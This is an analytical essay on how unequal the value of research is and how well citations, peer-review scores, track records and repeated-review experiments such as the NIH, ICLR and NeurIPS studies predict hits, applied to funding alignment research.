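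Scherer and colleagues examined 110 high-technology companies that went public in the 1980s. An investor who put $1,000 into each would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995, slightly more than the $501,908 from investing in the NASDAQ stock index. Three companies, Adobe Systems, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of the total. Without them, the investor would have done much worse than the index.

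### Where heavy tails come from

Results can be heavy-tailed when the factors behind them multiply. If a project's success depends on eight factors and a researcher is 20% better than average on each, the result is 20% better if the factors add, but 4.3 times as good if they multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell curve, so products tend towards a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

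Scherer and colleagues found signs of this process in share prices. The share prices of the surviving companies in their sample rose and fell by nearly random percentages each month, and the companies became steadily more unequal. Only six of the 53 companies significantly continued an early upward trend. This is weaker evidence about research than it looks, because investors had already priced in any success they could foresee.

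Differences in projects' odds of success don't seem to be enough to explain how unequal the results of research are. Scherer and colleagues started from an earlier study of industrial research, in which 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market and 74% of those paid off. They simulated projects whose odds varied around these three figures but which all competed for a prize of the same size. The top 10% of projects earned only 24% of the profits. Their more detailed simulations produced results as unequal as the real ones only when the prizes themselves were very unequal. For a funder, this suggests that the size of the problem a project addresses may matter more than its odds of success.

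Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, showed that a small change to the multiplication model produces a power law instead of a log-normal. In their version, investors with identical talent multiply their money by a random factor each period until the business fails at a random moment. If the business is profitable on average, the distribution of their final wealth approaches a power law.

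A second source is cumulative advantage, in which success attracts more success. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) models a paper's citation rate as the product of the citations it already has, a term that declines as its ideas age, and its *fitness*, meaning how strongly the scientific community responds to it. In this model a paper's lifetime citations are 30(e^λ − 1), where λ is its fitness relative to other papers. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations, one with λ = 2 gets 192, and one with λ = 3 gets 573, eleven times as many as the first. Citation counts therefore exaggerate any underlying differences in quality.

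### Equal scientists with unequal citations

Klebanov and Kuvaeva took cumulative advantage to its extreme by assuming that all scientists have the same ability. In their model, the chance that a paper with k − 1 citations will never receive another is 1/(ak + b), which falls as citations accumulate. If a and b are both 1, half of all papers are never cited. A paper with one citation has a one-in-three chance of never getting another, and a paper with nine has a one-in-eleven chance. Multiplying the chances of continuing shows that one paper in ten gets at least nine citations and one in a hundred gets at least 99. For large numbers of citations, the model gives a power law with α = 1/a.

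Every paper in this model is equally good when it appears, but citations end up about as unequal as in real data. A heavy tail in citations is therefore not evidence that some papers or scientists are better than others. A funder that looked for what the model's most-cited scientists have in common would find many patterns, but none would help it choose grants.

Klebanov and Kuvaeva go further and call citation counts meaningless as an indicator of scientific value, but their model shows only that luck could produce the whole tail. If scientists were equal, luck would average out over a long career and their average citations per paper would converge. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model without differences in ability against their physicists' records and rejected it. Their preferred model multiplies a lasting personal factor by a luck factor drawn anew for each paper. Luck is distributed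 much more unequally than ability. Daniel and Todd calculate that the top 1% of luck draws hold 8.7% of all luck, while the top 1% of scientists hold 3.1% of all ability.

Those shares imply that ability accounts for about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, though it matters far more over a whole career. Even outstanding scientists write mostly ordinary papers, at least as measured by citations. In *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023), about 15% of the papers by 20 Nobel laureates and other prize winners had received about 85% of their author's citations.

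"Ability" in Sinatra's model is anything that raises a scientist's citations throughout a career, which could include a famous university or a fashionable field. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared the text of nearly 20 million papers with the citations between them. Leading countries received more citations than others doing similar research, and the gap was growing. Some of what the model counts as a scientist's ability may therefore be the effect of the country they work in.

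Patents offer a rare chance to compare citations with another measure of value. *The Value of European Patents*, which used a large survey of the monetary value of patents, found that heavily cited patents tended to be worth more, including at the top of the range. But citations are a very noisy signal of value, since even combined with three other indicators they explained only 2.7% of the variation.

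### Citation data on alignment research

Nobody appears to have published the share of citations held by the top 1% or 10% of alignment papers. The largest relevant count, *Still a drop in the bucket* by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers about 45,000 articles on AI safety, broadly defined, from 2018 to 2023. These articles had been cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. An average doesn't show how unequal the counts are, and this one includes a lot of work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field.

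Neighbouring fields have more detailed data. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI systems, which have a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. If these counts are log-normal, the gap between median and mean implies that s is about 2.2 and that the top 10% of papers received about 81% of the citations. These estimates are rough, partly because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

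*Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, found a median of 2 citations per paper and a mean of 6.5. The top 1%, ten or eleven papers averaging about 175 citations, received 27% of all citations. A log-normal curve drawn through the median and the 95th percentile predicts the 99th percentile fairly well (52 citations, against an actual 47), but it predicts only an 18% share for the top 1%. In a field with a few thousand papers, the share going to the top 1% can depend on a handful of papers.

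Alignment has at least one comparable outlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to *What holds AI safety together*, a study of co-authorship. That is about 180 times ETO's average, although counts from different databases are hard to compare. For example, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that AI papers have, on average, about 1.9 times as many citations in Semantic Scholar as in OpenAlex.

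*What holds AI safety together* considered a citation analysis of the field but found no sensible way to do one for a fast-moving mixture of posts and preprints. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also chose co-authorship over citations, which they considered noisy, for their study of 6,442 conference papers. They found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. These connections may be valuable, but they don't measure how much a paper helped make AI systems safer.

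Researchers who use citations to judge alignment work can add to the inequality they are measuring. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began with 576 papers that cited four chosen works, sorted them by citation count as a "weak proxy" for quality and impact, and eventually kept 94 for close reading. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it makes a paper with an early lead in citations more likely to be read, discussed and cited again.

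Wang and colleagues found that early and long-term citation counts are correlated for most papers, but not for the papers that eventually receive the most citations. Much alignment research is only a few years old, so its current citation ranking is least reliable for the papers a funder most wants to identify.

### What citations leave out

Many alignment results never enter the citation record. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field, drew on forum posts and a year of Twitter as well as research papers. ETO's data leave out non-public research, which matters because the companies building the most capable systems do much of the work on alignment. An engineer who uses a published method to train a company's next model, or an official who uses a research finding to draft a safety rule, may never write anything that cites the research.

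Citation counts also can't show whether a paper changed the direction of research or only attracted attention. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a University of Hong Kong study of 399,881 AI papers, measures attention by citations in the first five years and uses a separate index to estimate whether a paper redirected later research. For a funder, a paper that turns a field away from an unpromising approach could be worth more than a popular contribution to that approach.

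A more serious problem is that citation counts don't measure harm, because they can't fall below zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which OpenAI published in 2022, is one of the five papers Asta cites most often. It describes an alignment technique that also made language models much more useful as products. Its citation count would be just as high if the technique had made AI development more dangerous overall.

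Daniel and Todd point out that top shares become misleading when some values are negative. Suppose a hundred projects together do 100 units of good and 80 units of harm, and the best one does 30 units of good. That project accounts for 30% of the benefits but 150% of the net total of 20. If the harm rose to 100 units, the net total would be zero and the project's share of it would be undefined. A claim that the top 1% of alignment research holds most of the value is therefore hard to interpret unless harmful work is rare or counted separately.

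### Whether alignment is more unequal than its citations

The value of alignment research is probably more unequal than its citations. Most current methods may fail on systems much more capable than today's, with only one or two still working. Nearly all the value would then come from the research behind those one or two, even if papers on the failed methods had thousands of citations. A few companies train the most capable systems, so a single decision to adopt a method could matter more than hundreds of academic papers that mention it. A paper's citations are also limited by the number of other papers written. The patent data support this view too, because the monetary value of inventions is usually more concentrated than citations are. But a patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention, which can make private returns more unequal than the benefit to society.

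The opposing view is that safety comes from many modest contributions. Suppose a company has five independent safeguards, each of which stops half of the dangerous failures that reach it. About 3% of failures get through all five, and removing any one would double that number, so the five are equally valuable and no single idea decides whether the system is safe. But real safeguards may share a weakness, in which case a sixth that fails for different reasons could be worth more than the first five together.

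Even a decisive method would probably depend on earlier work, such as tools for examining models, tests that exposed flaws in rival methods, and abandoned attempts that showed its inventors what to try. If the result required every piece, crediting each with the full value would count that value several times. Researchers tend to cite the final paper rather than the earlier work, which makes the value look more concentrated than it was.

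Replaceability also makes the value of results less unequal. If another group would have reached a brilliant result six months later, the discovery is worth only the benefit of having it six months earlier. That benefit may still be large if companies are about to deploy dangerous systems, but it is far less than the full value of the method. The largest differences would come from important ideas that nobody else was close to finding, which may not be the most celebrated ones.

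The disagreement is about how contributions combine. If safety depends on the best available method, the value of research is likely to be very heavy-tailed, and an ordinary project adds little. Ordinary projects are worth much more if safety depends on many safeguards working together. In that case, a funder that drops them to look for a single breakthrough could leave the breakthrough without the supporting work it needs.

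## What review scores and track records have foretold

In the log-normal model, the advantage of choosing research by forecast rather than at random depends partly on r, the accuracy of the forecast. The best evidence on r comes from peer review, because reviewers have scored hundreds of thousands of applications and papers whose later citations anyone can count. Scientists' track records are another source of forecasts. Either kind of forecast might do well on average but still miss the most successful work.

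### NIH scores and later citations

NIH committees give applications a percentile score. A score of 5 means that only 5% of the committee's applications did as well or better, so lower scores are better.

In 2015, two economists compared these scores with the output of 137,215 research grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. Papers from the median grant had 116 citations, and the mean across grants was 291. If the distribution is log-normal, the ratio of mean to median implies an s of about 1.4, similar to the figure for drug profits.

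Among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation (about ten points) worse was associated with 20% fewer citations. Some of this gap could reflect reviewers' respect for well-known applicants, so the economists also controlled for each applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution. The gap shrank only to 15%, so the applicant's record did not explain most of what the scores predicted.

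The scores predicted highly cited papers slightly better than they predicted citations overall. The figures below include all the controls.

| Outcome | Change when the score is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Total citations | −15% |
| Papers in the top 5% of their year | −16% |
| Papers in the top 1% | −19% |
| Papers in the top 0.1% | −22% |

This is the most direct evidence that reviewers can recognise hits in advance. But it covers only applications that the NIH funded, so it can't show how many hits the committees rejected.

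Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Even among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

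They also calculated an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.54. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half has a better score than one from the less-cited half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. Fang and colleagues took the result as support for a partial lottery.

The two analyses are compatible. The economists tested whether scores predict outcomes across the whole range of funded grants, including some that scored worse than 40, while Fang and colleagues tested whether scores can rank the applications that compete for funding today. Those applications differ less from one another, so there is less for a score to predict.

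How well scores seem to predict citations also depends on the statistic used. Fang and colleagues found 9.6 fewer citations for each additional percentile point, so grants scoring about 5 led to roughly 96 more citations than grants scoring about 15. That difference is a third of the average in the economists' sample. Yet scores account for less than 1% of the variation in citations, because citations differ so much between grants with the same score.

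Some of this difference may be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH was becoming more selective, and that the NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite poor scores. The economists compared grants from the same committee and year, which accounts for the changes over time but not for the budget cuts.

If the economists' estimates hold within the top fifth, funding the top tenth would produce about 8% more citations than drawing lots among the top fifth, and 12% more papers in the top 0.1%. A funder could easily lose gains of that size by spending more on ranking. The gains may also come mostly from the very best scores. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such advantage at worse scores. A funder could therefore pick the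 few applications that reviewers find outstanding and draw lots among the other good ones, much as Avin proposes.

Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, examined whether review scores predicted which of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart institute would produce a paper with more citations than 90% of papers of the same topic, type and year. Scores distinguished these grants from the others with an AUC of only 0.52, as Wang (2026) reports in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. If a grant that produced such a paper were randomly paired with one that didn't, the successful grant would have the better score about 52 times in 100. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* counted 13,507 of these papers, about two per grant, so producing at least one was too common to count as a hit. The result is therefore weak evidence about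 whether reviewers can recognise rarer successes.

Smaller studies have produced mixed results. Berg's analysis of more than 400 renewed NIH grants, cited by Fang and colleagues, found no correlation between scores and publications. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 grants from another research programme. Samples this small can easily mislead. If the true correlation is 0.09, as in Fang and colleagues' data, a study of 400 grants has less than an even chance of detecting it.

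In 2018, Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies. According to Wang, they concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance, and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work. Such a bias would make real panels like the timid panel in the earlier example, which funded only safe projects. The economists' results don't rule this out, because their data don't include the innovative proposals that the NIH rejected.

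### Outcomes that funders never see

Range restriction weakens the correlations in all these studies, because they follow only funded grants. Suppose reviewers score ten applications from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and the projects turn out to be worth 3, 1, 5, 2, 6, 4, 8, 10, 7 and 9, in order of score. Across all ten, the correlation between score and value is 0.83. If the funder supports only the top four, their scores are 7, 8, 9 and 10, their values are 8, 10, 7 and 9, and the correlation is zero. The scores were still useful, since the four funded projects are worth 8.5 on average and four chosen by lottery would average 5.5. But if the funder had money for only two of those four, the scores would not help it choose better than a lottery.

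Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, showed how narrow the range of scores is among applications the NIH funds. Of 39,337 applications in 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded 17%, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better. They compared this with a screening test for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training overall, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

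Fang and colleagues' AUC for the NIH implies a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and the logarithm of citations among applications in the top fifth. If both follow bell curves, as in the log-normal model, the correlation among all applications would be about 0.19. This is close to the model's weaker forecast (r = 0.2), which still did much better than a lottery when results were very unequal. This rough correction assumes that scores are equally informative about low-scoring applications, which nobody can check without funding some of them.

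Using funded grants to test review scores has other problems. About 15% of the grants in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that were funded ahead of others with better scores. NIH staff chose these by hand and often negotiated improvements first. They funded only about 3% of applications that scored between 35 and 40. Such grants probably do better than a typical application with the same score would, which makes the scores look less informative than they are. But the NIH also made its largest cuts to the budgets and durations of grants with poor scores, which would make the scores look more informative.

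The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a 2009 economic stimulus law, made it possible to partly get around range restriction by allowing the heart institute to fund applications that had missed its usual cutoff. *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the cutoff. The grants that had missed it were shorter and smaller, but Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others.

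This gives some support to funding applications further down the list, but it doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. If the grants varied as much as NIH grants in general, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about a third between groups of this size. The economists' estimates predict a gap of only 15% for applications ten points apart, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Measuring impact per dollar might also favour short grants, if a project's first papers are the cheapest to produce. We can learn almost nothing about hits from this comparison, because the top 1% of 165 grants is only one or two.

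### Rejected papers and golden tickets

Reviewers often disagree, and some funders suspect averaging their scores makes them miss the best ideas. A *golden ticket* lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer one golden ticket in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. The idea resembles Karnofsky's argument for relying on one person's judgement.

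Rejected conference papers allow a better test than grants do, because the research has already been done. Authors can still post the paper online or publish it elsewhere, and other researchers can cite it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. Wang used 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020, when reviewers had only four possible scores.

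Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have chosen if it had room for a few more. Three rules ranked papers by their average score, their highest single score, or how much the reviewers disagreed. The rule meant to imitate a golden ticket was based on lone support, measured by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers.

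The outcome was each paper's citation percentile within its year, over a two-year window. The table shows how many percentile points better each rule did than a lottery among all the rejected papers. A budget of 10% means extra places equal to 10% of the papers the conference accepted, or 686 in all. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Rule | Budget of 1% | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
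| Highest single score | 9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Disagreement | 0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone support | 3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Choosing papers by average score clearly beat choosing them by lottery, even among papers already rejected. The gain at a budget of 10% implies a correlation of roughly 0.13 between average scores and later citation percentiles within the rejected pool. Correcting for range restriction raises this to about 0.2 across all accepted and rejected papers, close to the estimate for the NIH. The ICLR result is probably more relevant to alignment, since much alignment research is machine learning. But conference reviewers read finished papers, which should be easier to judge than plans.

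Selecting by lone support was equivalent to a lottery, within five percentile points, at a budget of 10% but not at 5%. Wang set that margin after seeing preliminary results. At a budget of 1%, where the rule selects only the most extreme cases, the interval is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large loss.

Papers with one very high score tend to have high averages too, so the success of the highest single score doesn't by itself support golden tickets. When Wang adjusted for the average, the gain at the 10% budget disappeared. Another analysis compared 698 pairs of papers from the same year with identical average scores and the same number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a score good enough for acceptance. Those papers finished 0.2 percentile points higher on average, well within the margin of error.

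These results count against treating one reviewer's lone enthusiasm as a signal, but they don't test real golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket has to decide which paper deserves it most, and may know things the scores don't reflect. ICLR also gives reviewers a new alias for each paper, so Wang couldn't check whether some reviewers are unusually good at spotting neglected work. The trusted specialist Karnofsky had in mind may also be a better judge than an anonymous reviewer who happened to like a paper.

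Wang also found no citation record for 30% of the rejected papers. The main results hold under three plausible assumptions about these papers, but without any assumptions, the lone-support rule could be about 30 points better or worse than a lottery.

Wang measured average percentiles and did not test whether any rule found more of the top-cited papers, which is the most serious gap for a hits-based funder. Wang acknowledges the problem: "A null on the mean is not a null on the tail." Suppose ten papers all finish at the 60th percentile, while in a second set of ten, nine finish at the 50th and one at the 99.9th. The first set has an average percentile five points higher. But if citations are log-normal with s = 1.3, the second set has more than four times as many citations, and if value is log-normal with s = 2, the second set is worth about 30 times as much.

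Testing the tail directly would be hard. Only 455 of the 686 papers that the lone-support rule selected at the 10% budget have a known citation record. Even if rejected papers reached the top 1% as often as submissions in general, fewer than five of the 455 would be in it. Wang's data are public, though, and counting papers in the top 10% would be more practical.

Other evidence on disagreement is also inconclusive. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) did not find that applications that divided reviewers led to more citations, but they could study only 227 funded grants, and applications with just one enthusiastic reviewer had probably missed the funding cutoff. At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, where programme directors choose the projects, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about. According to Wang, this did not significantly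 reduce short-term project performance. The ARPA-E evidence shows that a funder can back contested ideas without an obvious loss, but not that those ideas produce more hits.

Reviewers reject some work that later does well. Wang cites *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* by Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) as evidence that rejected work can succeed for reasons no panel could have seen. But a funder also needs to know how many hits the same reviewers accepted. A panel that accepts 5% of papers and half of all hits finds ten times as many hits as a lottery that accepts the same number of papers would on average.

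### What a scientist's record predicts

Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last. A grant that supports five of a scientist's thirty papers therefore has a one-in-six chance of including the most-cited one, and the funder can't improve those odds by choosing when to award it.

The number of citations a scientist's best paper will get is easier to predict. A scientist whose personal factor is twice as high can expect twice as many citations for every paper, including the best. Luck also matters less for the best of many papers than for a single paper, because a scientist who keeps publishing will probably get lucky at least once.

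Daniel and Todd describe the model in enough detail to calculate how well a scientist's track record would predict later citations. The table shows the correlation between the average logarithm of citations per past paper and the logarithm of later citations, assuming the model is right and the scientist writes 30 more papers.

| Past papers available | Next paper | Best of the next 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
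| 5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Even perfect knowledge of a scientist's personal factor would predict their next paper only moderately well. But five past papers would predict the best of the next 30 with a correlation of r = 0.5, the same as the stronger forecast in the earlier tables. Hits may therefore be more predictable for a funder that supports people for many years than for one that funds individual projects.

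Patient funding has some independent support. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso of a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. NIH renewals may work the opposite way. A 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt suggests that reviewers penalise scientists who change direction, although changing direction might be how a scientist with a good record finds the next hit.

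The table probably makes track records look too useful, because Sinatra's sample of physicists excludes anyone who started well and then left research. Daniel and Todd say estimates of the personal factor work for scientists at least about 15 years into their careers. Few alignment researchers have been in the field that long. The personal factor may also partly reflect a scientist's employer or country.

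The factor may not be constant either. Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that scientists have *hot streaks*, short periods when their work does unusually well. A scientist's most-cited papers therefore tend to come close together, whereas under Sinatra's model their timing would be independent. Streaks still seem to start at random, but a funder could respond once one had begun. A scientist who has just had a hit may be more likely to have another than the model implies, and one whose only hit was ten years ago may be less likely.

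Some forecasts of scientific careers look much more accurate than they are. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, used data on 1.7 million computer scientists to predict each one's *h-index*, the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Their model explained 92% of the variation in the index five years later and 75% ten years later.

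But an h-index can't fall, and it includes all of a scientist's old papers. The current index alone explains about 87% of the variation in the index five years later, so the model's other information adds little. Daniel and Todd also warn that h-index forecasts in general can succeed by predicting more citations to old papers, even if they predict little about new ones.

The h-index is also a poor measure of hits, since a paper with 10,000 citations can't raise it by more than one. Dong and colleagues chose the h-index partly because citation counts are so unequal that they are hard to predict. They found papers by authors with a high h-index harder to forecast than those by authors with a low one, which is a bad sign for a funder interested mainly in the top of the distribution.

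Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, are an early sign of ability, available before any research. In a 2018 study that Daniel and Todd cite, Agarwal and Gaulé found that each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, ten extra points would correspond to about 55% more citations. Reputation in a research field can't have influenced these scores, as it might influence grant reviews. But a good result may help a student get into a better university, so part of the difference could come from later opportunities. The contest also covers only mathematics, and its problems already have known solutions, so a similar test might be less useful in alignment, where choosing the right problem may be most of the difficulty.

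### Early citations

Early citations predict later citations much better than review scores do. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016. Citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.81 with citations in 2020 and 0.64 with citations in 2023. Appearing at a particular conference or journal never had a correlation above 0.14 with citations. That comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because acceptance at one venue is a yes-or-no fact and can't closely track large differences in citations.

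About a million papers in the medical database PubMed appeared in 2016, and 2% of them received at least 20 citations in the following year. In their fourth year after publication, these papers averaged 56 citations, compared with 30 for papers in *Science* and 28 for papers in *Nature*.

According to Church and colleagues' figures, nearly all of the roughly 290 papers with the most citations in the fourth year were among the 2% of papers with at least 20 citations in the first year after publication. However, Wang, Song and Barabási found that early counts are a poor guide to which papers are most cited over longer periods.

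In *Prediction of highly cited papers*, Newman (2013) tested a forecast he had made five years earlier. In 2008 he had compared the citations of 2,407 papers on network science with those of other papers from about the same time. He predicted that papers cited far more than their contemporaries would go on to attract a lot of attention, even if they still had few citations. Five years later, the 50 papers furthest above their contemporaries, among those with at least five citations in 2008, had gained a median of 238 more citations, compared with 10 for the whole set.

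Newman also compared his picks with random groups of 50 papers that had the same total number of citations in 2008. Those groups gained a median of only 16. This comparison exaggerates his success, because a group could reach that total with a few highly cited papers and dozens of ordinary ones. A fairer measure is the ratio of new citations to old ones, which was 5.2 for his picks and 2.2 for the comparison groups, so his method did find papers whose citations were about to grow unusually fast.

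Newman's published list of 20 leading papers is a more direct test of predicting hits. By 2013, a paper needed 295 citations to be in the top 1% of the field. Four of the 20 had already passed that number in 2008, and eight of the other 16 passed it over the next five years. This is a good record, since no more than about 3% of the original papers could have been in the top 1% by then. But the 50 papers that were already the most cited would have been a better choice for future citations alone. They gained a median of 376.

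A funder can use such a forecast only after the paper is finished, either to support research that builds on it or to fund the author again. In Sinatra's model, the correlation between the logarithms of citations to two papers by the same scientist is only 0.18. Citations to one paper therefore predict citations to the author's next paper about as well as review scores seem to predict grant results.

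## Experiments with repeated review and random funding

Review scores may predict results badly because reviewers disagree, or because they agree about qualities that matter little to later success. Having a second, independent panel review the same work shows how much of the problem is disagreement, without waiting years to see how the work turns out.

### Why disagreement limits foresight

A panel's score for an application is the score that an average panel would give it plus a deviation that depends on which reviewers are on the panel. A second panel has its own deviation, so the correlation between the two panels' scores, which statisticians call *reliability*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves.

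The deviation depends only on who happened to review the project, so it is unrelated to the project's value. Even if the average of all panels' scores predicted value perfectly, the correlation between a single panel's scores and value would be only the square root of the reliability. For example, if two panels' scores have a correlation of 0.25, the correlation between a typical panel's forecasts and value can't be above 0.5. An unusually perceptive panel could exceed this limit, but the funder would need a record of its past forecasts to identify it.

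Reviewers can agree closely and still forecast badly. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree with each other but choose badly. They also argue that some inconsistency may be useful, because it keeps reviewers from all mistakenly rejecting the same kind of paper.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

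Cortes and Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2014. They randomly split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge the same tenth or so of the submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, describe a larger version they ran as chairs in 2021. Reviewers that year did not know that another committee was judging the same paper.

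| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Papers on which the decisions differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The last row attracted the most attention because it implies that rerunning the process would replace half of the accepted papers. A correlation of 0.55 between committees produces about that much turnover when a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated committees with that correlation and found that their lists of accepted papers overlapped by 50.5%. A reliability of 0.55 allows an r of up to 0.74, so the NeurIPS results don't rule out good forecasts.

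Some authors in 2021 put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more favourable, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ. Submissions to the conference have also grown, from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the conference's earlier growth had made decisions more arbitrary, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

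Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 review scores with citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

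Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation and explains part of this difference. If scores were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of roughly 0.15 among the accepted papers. The actual correlation is lower than that, so scores are probably less informative near the top. That would weaken the case for fine ranking in the log-normal model, which assumes they are equally informative at every level.

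Reviewers did slightly better when the conference asked them directly about impact. Their yes-or-no answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

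### Grant reviewers

Reviewers seem to agree less about grant applications than about finished papers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

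Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to each other, but not to other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) report that two Finnish panels judging the same proposals did little better, with agreement of 0.23 on a similar scale. Averaging the scores of individual reviewers produced the same figure.

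All the applications in Pier's experiment had won NIH funding, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers could tell good applications from excellent ones, but not whether they could recognise bad ones.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample with the same limitation. They had 412 scientists review 48 applications, half of which the NIH had initially rejected but later funded in revised form. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

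The reviewers agreed most about the researcher leading the project and least about criteria such as the project's significance. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count publications and past grants. Agreement about a researcher's record is therefore not evidence that the record predicts anything, though the citation data in the previous section suggest that it does.

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliability figures for two other funders. The table shows the highest r each figure allows. The last column shows how much more value a funder would get at that r than from a lottery, if it funded the top 10% of applications and project values were log-normal with s = 2.

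| Reviews | Reliability | Highest possible r | Multiple of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, three reviewers | 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 0.18–0.37 | 0.42–0.61 | 3.3–4.7 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.38–0.55 | 0.62–0.74 | 4.8–5.8 |
| NeurIPS | 0.55–0.59 | 0.74–0.77 | 5.8–6.0 |

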